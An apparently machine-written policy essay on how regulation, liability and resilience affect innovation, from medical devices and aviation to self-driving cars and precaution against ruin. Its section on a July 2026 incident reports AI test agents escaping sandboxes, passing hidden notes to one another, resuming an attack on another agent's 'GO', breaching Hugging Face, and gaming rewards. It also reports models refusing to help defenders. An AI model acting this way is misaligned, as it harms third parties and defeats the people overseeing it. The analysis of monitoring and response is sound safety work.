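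Lawsuits against device makers did less harm to innovation. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major case, which lasted about seven years on average, a firm was roughly 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the kind at issue. But its other product lines carried on as before, its patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during or after a case were also less often associated with death and injury. Still, seven years is a long time to wait for a better device, and the sample offers little evidence about small firms, which a large lawsuit might bankrupt.

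### Lighter approval for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally have to supply clinical evidence before they can sell them. For Class II, they usually have to show that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. For Class I, registering the factory is generally enough. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, and *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the devices it moved with similar ones it didn't.

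After medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and the new patents were more valuable. Moving devices from Class II to Class I modestly increased patents, raised the number of new entrants by 72% and cut the price of medical procedures that used the devices by 32%. Small and inexperienced firms had the largest increases in innovation.

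Serious accidents did not rise significantly after the moves to Class II, and they fell after the moves to Class I. Rogers suggests that lawsuits replaced inspection. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's rules. In Class I they lost that defence, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Consistent with this explanation, the improvement came mainly from large firms, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy, and a later round of deregulation had no detectable effect on safety, because firms had already lost the defence.

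This is the most encouraging result in the field for a robustness-first approach, since it suggests that liability can replace some prior approval without making people less safe. The evidence on accidents is shaky, though. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler points out that the FDA's public database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991 and from manufacturers only in 1996, around when many of the moves to Class I took place. An apparent change in the number of accidents could therefore reflect a change in who reported them. Fiedler also notes that the percentages start from low numbers. In the version he discussed, a move to Class II added about 15 patents a year to a base of 8.

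The devices were also unusual for their class, because the FDA chose ones that experience had shown to be less risky. Rogers's results suggest that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can increase both innovation and danger. General-purpose AI agents are more like those early devices than like ventilator tubing, one of the products that moved to Class I.

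### Rules that steer invention towards safety

Rules can also cause innovation. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental regulation prompts firms to find improvements that partly, or more than fully, offset the cost of complying, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could stimulate cleaner technology. Galasso and Luo report that a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer found that such rules raised firms' research spending but did not necessarily produce more successful patent applications.

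There is good evidence that rules redirect research, but much less that they leave firms better off. Porter himself did not think all rules helped. In 1990 he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

Some evidence suggests that ordinary liability may encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research, relative to their size. This is only a correlation, and firms that do a lot of research may make riskier products. Galasso and Luo (2017) made a better comparison. After some American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patenting fell relative to other states. Doctors who are less worried about being sued have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries.

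Publicity can have a similar effect without any change in the law. In late 2009 the media reported that several CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo found that manufacturers then developed more technology to reduce radiation and released more new products. Buyers could demand safer scanners only because they had learned of the accidents, which is an argument for requiring AI developers to report accidents.

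Strict testing may also help a product spread. Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and found that stricter requirements encouraged doctors to adopt new stents by easing doubts about their quality. AI agents face similar doubts and might benefit in the same way.

### Aviation

Supporters of regulation often cite air travel. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues report that an American or Canadian passenger in 1959 had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years the odds in the US or EU have been about 1 in 29 million, more than a thousand times lower. They credit increasingly strict rules, beginning with the 1958 law that created the Federal Aviation Administration.

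Rules surely helped, but these figures can't show how much, because there was no unregulated airline industry to compare with. Jet engines became more reliable over the same period, radar and simulators improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. The record does establish that strict certification is compatible with enormous growth, and few people would fly if one departure in 25,000 still ended in a fatal crash.

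Certification has also made aircraft designers conservative. Approving a change to an old design costs less than approving a new design, so manufacturers have a reason to keep modifying old ones. Boeing based the 737 MAX on an aircraft first certified in 1967. It added software that could push the nose down, partly so that the new version would handle like the older ones and pilots would need little retraining. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's mistakes and weak oversight were the main causes, but the incentive to avoid certifying a new design made this kind of modification more attractive.

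Makers of small aircraft suffered more from liability. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, some over planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna started production again. A recession and a glut of used planes had also hurt sales in the 1980s, so liability was probably not the only reason Cessna stopped.

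### The Asilomar conference

The Asilomar conference is the usual example of scientists who paused their research and lost little. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

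Research then moved fast. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, its scientists and their collaborators made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. The US government issued guidelines in 1976, after the conference, and loosened them as it became clear that the feared accidents weren't happening.

The race to make insulin shows that the precautions did hinder some research. A team at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which the American guidelines allowed only in a laboratory with the strictest containment. The team flew to a British military site to do the experiment, but contamination ruined it. Genentech's group won by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict. The rules favoured one method over another, but they did not prevent the production of insulin.

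We can't tell how much sooner other discoveries would have come without the pause. It was also unusually easy to organise, because few laboratories could do the work and little money yet depended on it. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, so Asilomar shows how caution affected research when the danger was small, but not whether these precautions would have stopped a dangerous organism. Even so, a short pause with clear conditions for resuming did not cripple the field.

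### Waymo and Cruise

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison for AI agents, because they are AI systems that act in public, where mistakes can kill. In August 2023 California allowed Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but its software misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country and later admitted to filing a false report about the crash. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more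 than $10 billion on the company.

Waymo, which kept its permits, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 but did not admit everyone in San Francisco until June 2024. In a new city, it usually started with specialists behind the wheel, then carried employees before admitting the public. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

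Waymo's driverless cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, according to the company's own analysis of 127 million miles up to September 2025. The result is impressive, but Waymo chose the comparison, and the distance is still too short to show much about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.5 deaths over that distance. Gradual expansion also doesn't catch every fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after an update that should have prevented this. Waymo issued a recall in December.

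The two companies worked under the same Californian rules, so comparing them can't show whether strict rules help or hurt innovation. The comparison does show that a cautious company can succeed commercially, although Waymo also had a richer parent company and an earlier start. California's permits let officials stop one company without stopping its more careful rival.

Arizona's experience is harder to interpret, because it welcomed self-driving tests with few conditions and attracted both Uber and Waymo. Uber moved cars there after California revoked their registrations in 2016. In March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's safety driver was looking away. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo, which now leads the industry, first offered driverless rides to the public in Arizona.

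### Thin evidence on AI rules

There is little direct evidence of how AI rules affect innovation, and much of what has been published on either side is argument rather than measurement. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act, which puts stricter requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring and health care, will help innovation by giving firms legal certainty and winning users' trust. They do not compare firms or products before and after the Act. They also count only responsible innovation as innovation. By that definition, a rule that kept a harmful product off the market would not have reduced innovation, so they assume part of what they set out to prove.

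Abiri argues that clear rules attract investment and that uncertain liability paralyses firms. He also says that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both also had government help, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of the standards. His evidence is more useful against the claim that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a country gains little by dropping a safety test to save a few months.

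Some companies have held back AI products in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. Its main complaint was about data protection rather than the AI Act, and companies that dislike a law have an interest in exaggerating its effects. Withholding a product from Europe deprives Europeans of its use, but the research still happens.

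AI laws may produce better evidence. The AI Act requires every EU country to provide a regulatory sandbox, and researchers could compare the firms admitted with similar firms that narrowly missed a place. Some laws also impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers keep stopping just below that amount, as French firms stopped at 49 employees, economists can estimate what the duties cost.

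### Timing, clarity, fixed costs and who pays

No single study has tested which features of a rule harm innovation most, and the industries here differ greatly. Still, four features explain much of what happened.

Fixed costs hurt small firms most. In a survey of mostly young American device companies, getting a Class II device to market cost $24 million on average. That comes to $24 per device if a firm sells a million, but $24,000 if it sells a thousand. Large firms can therefore tolerate, and may even welcome, rules that keep out new competitors. An AI law could avoid much of this problem by making its requirements depend on what a system can do and how many people it affects. But if those requirements begin abruptly at some size, firms will try to stay below it.

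The effect of liability also depends on who bears it and what they earn from taking the risk. Suppose a supplier makes $50,000 a year from selling plastic to implant makers and faces a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million judgment. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so it will refuse to sell, even if the implants are worth far more than that to patients. A company that publishes a free AI model could be in the same position if courts held it responsible for everything others built with it. Liability works better when it falls on firms that can prevent the harm, profit from the product and pay for the damage.

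Unclear rules lead firms to give up things the law would have allowed. One German developer removed several small apps because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation", not because anyone had found them unlawful. Clear rules can save time even when they are hard to meet. American regulators approved risky new medical devices faster after publishing objective guidelines for them, while the novelty of the technology made little difference. General-purpose AI is a hard case, because a regulator can't write precise tests for uses nobody has thought of yet.

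The effect of timing is the hardest to judge. Eguiluz and colleagues cite David Collingridge's dilemma that a new technology is easy to change but nobody knows what needs changing, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. An early rule is therefore bound to be wrong in places, and how much it hinders innovation in the long run depends on how quickly officials correct it. Officials began loosening the guidelines on recombinant DNA within a few years. The FDA took nearly a decade to move contact lenses to a less strictly regulated class, partly because the evidence it relied on belonged to the manufacturers.

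## Catching and correcting failures after release

Some failures will happen even under a robustness-first approach, so it depends on people noticing and correcting them. The FDA could take nearly a decade to reclassify contact lenses because the lenses did not become more dangerous while it deliberated. An AI system that has gone wrong may do more damage every hour, and the people responsible for it may not know that anything is wrong.

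### Four ways to govern a new technology

The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort methods of governing new technologies by whether they take effect before or after harm occurs and whether they generally let people go ahead or hold them back. They give an example of where each method should be the main one.

| | Lets people go ahead | Holds people back |
|---|---|---|
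| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (altering a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car crash) |

Risk analysis estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, then reduces the risk to an acceptable level. This suits new chemicals, because laboratories can test them on cells and animals before they are sold. Making a flu virus more contagious calls for precaution, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. Liability suits self-driving cars, which should make roads safer overall but will still injure some people, who will need compensation. A power company is resilient if a storm cuts off few homes and engineers soon reconnect them.

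People use resilience measures after harm occurs, but they have to prepare most of them beforehand. For example, they have to install a kill switch while they still control the system.

Marchant and Stevens chose AI as their example for resilience partly because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". That reason has become much weaker, but their other reason, that nobody can foresee all the ways a complex technology will fail, still holds. They write that good resilience measures reduce the need for precaution, and that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. By their reasoning, then, relying on resilience for AI is justified only as long as the resilience measures work. A summary from ASU College of Law, where both work, says these measures should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution.

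### From staged release to revised rules

A robustness-first approach would begin with a staged release, which usually reveals common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, however serious they are. Suppose a company has built an AI agent that pays invoices and hopes to sell it to a million small businesses, but releases it to only 3,000 at first. If a fault affects one business in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that it will appear at least once in this group, and it will harm about three businesses instead of 1,000. If the fault affects one business in a million, the chance of seeing it at this stage is only 0.3%.

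The company then has to monitor the agent, for example by looking for duplicate payments. An alert helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the agent.

Incident reporting can help detect repeated failures. A bank may ignore one odd payment, but a shared register could show that twenty customers of different banks had the same problem with the same agent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call for governments to set up reporting systems and protect whistleblowers in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They point out that AI often contributes to harm in indirect and diffuse ways, which makes its effects harder to detect than those of smoking.

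Containment stops a failure from spreading while people work out what happened. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper by Jackson (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares the necessary measures to firebreaks in a forest. The company could limit how many payments the agent makes in an hour and which accounts it can use. A customer could keep some money in an account that the agent cannot reach. Containment is harder further from the agent. A data centre may run systems for many firms, and Jackson warns that its operator may struggle to tell which one is causing trouble. Local officials may also lack clear authority to disconnect it.

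The company has to correct the agent and recover the money, and in the meantime its customers need another way to pay their bills. Jackson therefore recommends keeping older or manual systems as a fallback, even though maintaining them costs money. A business with no fallback may have to keep using a faulty agent because its staff have forgotten how to work without it.

A duplicate payment is easy to compensate because it leaves a record. Marchant and Stevens doubt that victims could win in court when the cause of harm is unclear, as with lung damage from carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes that many manufacturers use. One of their remedies is to make firms show in advance that they could pay for damage. This addresses the risk of bankruptcy but doesn't help victims prove who caused the harm.

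The last step is to revise the rules. Many major American regulations take six to eight years to complete, according to research that Marchant and Stevens cite. At that pace, a rule started in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, would be finished between 2026 and 2028. Marchant and Stevens suggest compulsory reviews every few years, or sunset clauses, which end a rule unless officials renew it. In the 1990s, California required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles. It reviewed the programme every two years and eventually relaxed it. A two-year review is still slow for an AI agent, so most of the correction has to come from the earlier steps.

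### Avoid, defend, remedy

Governments and developers can also intervene before release. Bernardi and colleagues describe the path to harm as a chain in which someone develops an AI system, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and wider damage results. Limits on developing or spreading the system act on the first two links. Their paper is mainly about three kinds of measure that act later:

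- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence stops a dangerous use from causing the initial harm.
- Remedy reduces the damage that follows from the initial harm.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secret documents and sell them to a foreign government. The manufacturer could avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. As a remedy, it could place false documents on its servers in advance, so that a buyer would not know which to trust.

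Bernardi and colleagues argue that these later measures will matter more as more people become able to build powerful models. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. A government can't supervise everyone with a modest budget the way it can supervise a few large developers.

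The framework helps people think of defences, but it comes with no claim that the particular measures it lists would work. It also includes a warning that some harm may become impossible to remedy if it goes unchecked even temporarily.

### Measuring a country's resilience

A government deciding how far to rely on resilience needs to know how much it has. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability means the conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity means what the country can use right after a shock, including emergency services and cybersecurity professionals. Adaptive capacity means longer-term measures, such as security standards and training for future specialists.

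They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They concluded that it might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and better compliance with cybersecurity practices across government. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. They found no cybersecurity index with sufficiently detailed data, and much of the other data ranked countries against one another, so even the top-ranked country could be unprepared.

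Some of the suggested indicators are also indirect. The number of people in a country who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could stand in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, for example. But programmers are not much help in an emergency if none of them has access to the affected system. For now, the framework is better at finding gaps in a country's preparations than at showing that releasing a model there is safe.

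### How fast correction has to be

Correcting failures after release works only if people can see a failure, trace it to its source, and fix it faster than it spreads. The possible damage must also be limited to what society can bear.

Speed matters most when the harm grows exponentially. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every d hours, then after t hours it reaches

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

If the harm doubles every 6 hours, a 12-hour delay multiplies it by 4, while a five-day delay allows 20 doublings and multiplies it by more than a million. A response that would be quick for a public inquiry, or even for a company's weekly meeting, can therefore come far too late.

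Repair also has to outpace the spread of a fault. If each affected server passes the fault to one more every 6 hours, engineers must clean more than half of the affected servers in each period to reduce the total. If they clean only 40%, the total still grows by 20% every 6 hours, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

In practice, a failure can spread only until it has reached every vulnerable system. If only 500 servers are vulnerable, a fault that starts on one and doubles every 6 hours will reach all of them in a little over two days. Developers can therefore limit the damage by responding faster or by reducing the number of systems that a failure can reach. The second option is more dependable when nobody knows how soon the failure will be detected.

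### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on two of them broke out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible, so the failure happened before release but still affected another company.

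The following timeline combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal server, then reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
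| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the server; regained internet access by 8 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed login details and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that weekend or soon after |
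| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; an alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and told the public within five days of the agents first running code on its servers. OpenAI had far more information but took longer. Its agents had been leaving unauthorised messages for 68 days when the 19 July alert led to the investigation that uncovered the messages.

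The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and into an account on one other service. At OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says that the events did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. People download those models and run them elsewhere, so an altered one could have spread beyond Hugging Face's control.

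### Applying the conditions to the breach

People at OpenAI saw the failure early but did not grasp its importance. The team that noticed the messages in May and the leaders who handled the July incident had different understandings of what was happening. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the current version because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

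Tracing the source took longer than detecting the intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face had not determined which model the attackers were using, or whether it was publicly downloadable. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when, after its own investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI could trace the source because it still had records of its agents' actions. If someone had run an open-weight model on private computers, there might have been no company to contact Hugging Face. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon.

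One preventive safeguard reportedly hindered the response. According to the website Noqta, commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines. If the report is right, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restricting models can weaken defenders, although a safeguard that recognised verified security teams would also have solved the problem.

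OpenAI's first repair did not address the cause. Its engineers blocked a known route and rebuilt the server, but the agents found another way out because they were still working on the same tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the breach. Most of the agents had already got the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so attacking another company did not raise their scores.

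Earlier training may have encouraged this persistence. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around obstacles, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Automated trial and error can therefore reinforce unwanted behavior when nobody checks how an agent succeeded.

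The models' own restraint was unreliable. Some agents declined to take part. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Ordinary precautions might have been more effective. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT customers could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests by more than a factor of 100. It had left them off to measure what the models could do.

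### What changed afterwards

OpenAI says it has isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop and report a task that seems impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If harm doubled every 6 hours, a 30-minute delay would increase it by only about 6%. The rule also requires staff to justify continuing, whereas on 27 June they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. It will help only if the alert reaches the right people and they obey the rule even when stopping is expensive.

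Outsiders can check only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the breach of Hugging Face but leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the parts that reveal most about how OpenAI responds to trouble.

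In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. The problem therefore extended beyond one careless company. The three disclosures came within a few weeks, which suggests that an admission by one developer may encourage others to check their own tests.

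Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but another victim might not. Suppose an agent gets into a public health insurer's records and the agent's developer waits 12 weeks to tell the government. If the insurer has not noticed the intrusion, officials cannot investigate it or warn patients until the developer reports it. A legal duty to report would help, but only if the deadline runs from the first credible sign of unauthorised access. A developer that waits until it fully understands an incident may use up most of the time in which others could have limited the damage.

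### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson expects failures like these to become routine. He borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to respond. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable. Jackson therefore treats the international race in AI as a sprint to build advanced systems followed by a marathon to use them. The country or firm with the largest total benefit, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, wins the marathon.

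His main example is a rival that adopts AI later than the leading country but suffers 5% less damage. Suppose AI brings the leader $100 billion a year in benefits and $90 billion in damage, a net gain of $10 billion. The rival starts three years later with the same benefits but only $85.5 billion in damage, so it gains $14.5 billion a year. It catches up with the leader's total net gain less than seven years after it starts.

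The result depends heavily on how much damage AI does. If the leader's damage were only $20 billion a year, being 5% better at avoiding it would raise the rival's annual gain from $80 billion to $81 billion, and the rival would need 240 years to catch up. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less when accidents are rare and cheap. His example also leaves out the cost of resilience. The argument for resilience as insurance is persuasive, because nobody knows yet how costly AI accidents will be and many of the measures would also help against ordinary cyberattacks, power cuts and epidemics.

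Jackson's argument also gives companies a selfish reason to prepare, which may be more effective than an appeal to public spirit. Jackson cites a survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But a firm may gain little by protecting itself if failures can still reach it through careless suppliers. Jackson acknowledges this weakest-link problem and suggests that firms cooperate or governments take the lead.

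The main objection is that surviving small failures does not show that anyone is ready for a large one. A town with ten ambulances may handle one road accident a week for ten years, but those 520 successes are almost no evidence of what would happen if 50 accidents occurred in the same hour. A large failure can also disable the means of recovery. Perrow describes accidents in which one combination of faults starts a fire and silences the fire alarm. At OpenAI, the agents could read secrets that included login details for part of the company's security monitoring.

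Jackson largely accepts the objection. He sets aside the most extreme scenarios and says his argument is not a case against prevention. He also suggests that moderate failures could give people an early chance to build defences that would help in worse ones. This is true if people draw the right lesson from them. After the server failure of 4 July, OpenAI repaired what it took to be the problem and resumed testing, but a week later its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

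## Why rare, irreversible harm changes the argument

After the July breach, OpenAI and Hugging Face could repair their systems and resume work. Critics of a robustness-first approach worry more about failures from which nobody could recover. Wildavsky and Thierer both expected trial and error to work nearly everywhere, but they made exceptions for catastrophes. The critics think advanced AI may be one of those exceptions.

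This argument applies only to harm that is both irreversible and enormous. Someone who deletes the only copy of a photograph can't get it back, but the loss is small. The 2008 financial crisis did far more harm, but most economies recovered. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and how much that matters depends on what people can do with it.

### When one error ends the trials

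In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) take the idea of ruin from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but if he loses everything he has to stop betting, however good his next bet would have been. A species that has gone extinct can't recover either.

Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each round carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 70 rounds is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49.5%, so ruin is slightly more likely than not. Repeated attempts make a model that is usually wrong a good source of proofs, because it needs only one success, but they are dangerous when a single failure is ruinous. Trial and error works because people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. The 70th round is as dangerous as the first, even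 though 69 safe rounds look like an excellent record. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

That goes too far, because it matters how long "eventually" is. At a risk of one in 10,000 per round, the chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 6,900 rounds. That would take thousands of years if each round lasted a year, but a large company could get there in a morning if each round were one long task by an autonomous agent.

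The risk may also fall. Suppose it is 1% in the first round and halves in every round after that. The total chance of ruin is then about 2%, even if the rounds go on forever. Advocates of a robustness-first approach can argue that learning from small failures lowers the risk in this way, which is a real answer to the argument from ruin. But it works only if people learn enough about the large failure from the small ones, and learn it quickly enough. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June, but these did not prevent the breach in July.

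### Why past averages mislead

People usually estimate a risk from past events. This works well when the distribution has thin tails, meaning that extreme cases are too rare or too mild to affect the total much. Body weight is an example, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth, however, has a fat tail. Taleb and colleagues note that one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, so a survey that missed that person would badly underestimate the average.

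Suppose a fleet of AI agents has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and otherwise causes $1 million. The true average is about $11 million a year. Over 20 years, there is an 82% chance that the bad year never comes, and the recorded average is then $1 million, less than a tenth of the true one. If the bad year comes once, the recorded average is about $51 million, more than four times the true one. An insurer who charged $2 million a year would probably look prudent for those 20 years, even though the premium would cover less than a fifth of the average damage.

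Real losses come in more than two sizes. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α makes large losses more common. If m is $1 million and α is 1, a tenth of losses exceed $10 million and a hundredth exceed $100 million. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $2.3 million to the average. So do the rarer losses between $10 million and $100 million, and so does each further tenfold range. With no upper limit, the average is infinite, and no record of past losses, however long, will settle on it. If something caps each loss at $100 million, the average is only $5.6 million. In a fat-tailed world, a firebreak can be worth more than a better forecast.

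Connections between systems tend to make extreme harm more likely. If 1,000 companies have independent faults, a fault at one hardly changes the total harm, but if they all depend on the same model, they may all fail at once. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the banks before 2008. As the banks became more dependent on one another, small fluctuations in data going back to the 1980s hid the danger of a collapse and reassured people who judged the risk by that data.

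The paper also argues that where ruin is possible, more uncertainty means more danger, which reverses the common argument that forecasts of disaster are too uncertain to act on. Suppose a firm expects to break even and has $3 million in reserve. If its annual results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $1 million, the chance that it loses the whole reserve in a year is 0.13%. If the standard deviation is $2 million, the chance is 6.7%, about 50 times as high. The larger standard deviation also makes an unusually good year more likely, but a firm that has already gone bankrupt can't benefit from one.

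### A precautionary principle for ruin only

Taleb and colleagues would reserve precaution for risks that are both fat-tailed and systemic, meaning that the harm can spread through the whole system. Anyone proposing an action with such a risk would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would manage other risks in the ordinary way, by weighing benefits against drawbacks. In their view, genetically modified crops call for precaution because the crops can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. They would not apply it to nuclear power in small amounts, because an accident does local damage that engineers understand fairly well.

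The second classification shows how much applying the principle depends on judgement. The paper argues that harm from modified crops could spread widely, but it does not argue that any particular harm would be ruinous. If the possibility of spreading is enough, the principle covers many inventions. The paper does not discuss AI, but by its tests the principle would not apply to a model on an isolated computer and plausibly would apply to millions of connected agents running on the same model.

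The remedies restrict innovation less than the principle seems to. Taleb and colleagues say that progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stay local and people learn from them. They recommend barriers that stop shocks from spreading, so that people can experiment behind them. Jackson's firebreaks for AI agents serve much the same purpose. Both the critics and the advocates of robustness want this kind of contained experimentation, but Taleb and colleagues would not go ahead where nobody can build the barrier.

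A common objection to a precautionary principle is that nothing is completely safe, so the principle would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply, reasonably, that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. A harder objection to answer concerns their claim that permanent destruction is infinitely bad, so that any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Suppose that building an AI system carries a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, while not building it leaves a one-in-a-million chance that an engineered plague, which the system would have stopped, destroys civilisation. Both options are then infinitely bad, although not building the system is a thousand times more likely to end in ruin. To choose between them we have to compare the probabilities, which the infinite harm was supposed to make unnecessary.

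Taleb and colleagues would answer that people should remove dangers rather than add new technology to fight them, and that nature has survived trillions of variations. That record is reassuring about natural risks, but it provides little evidence about nuclear weapons or laboratory-made viruses, which will still exist if nobody builds the AI system.

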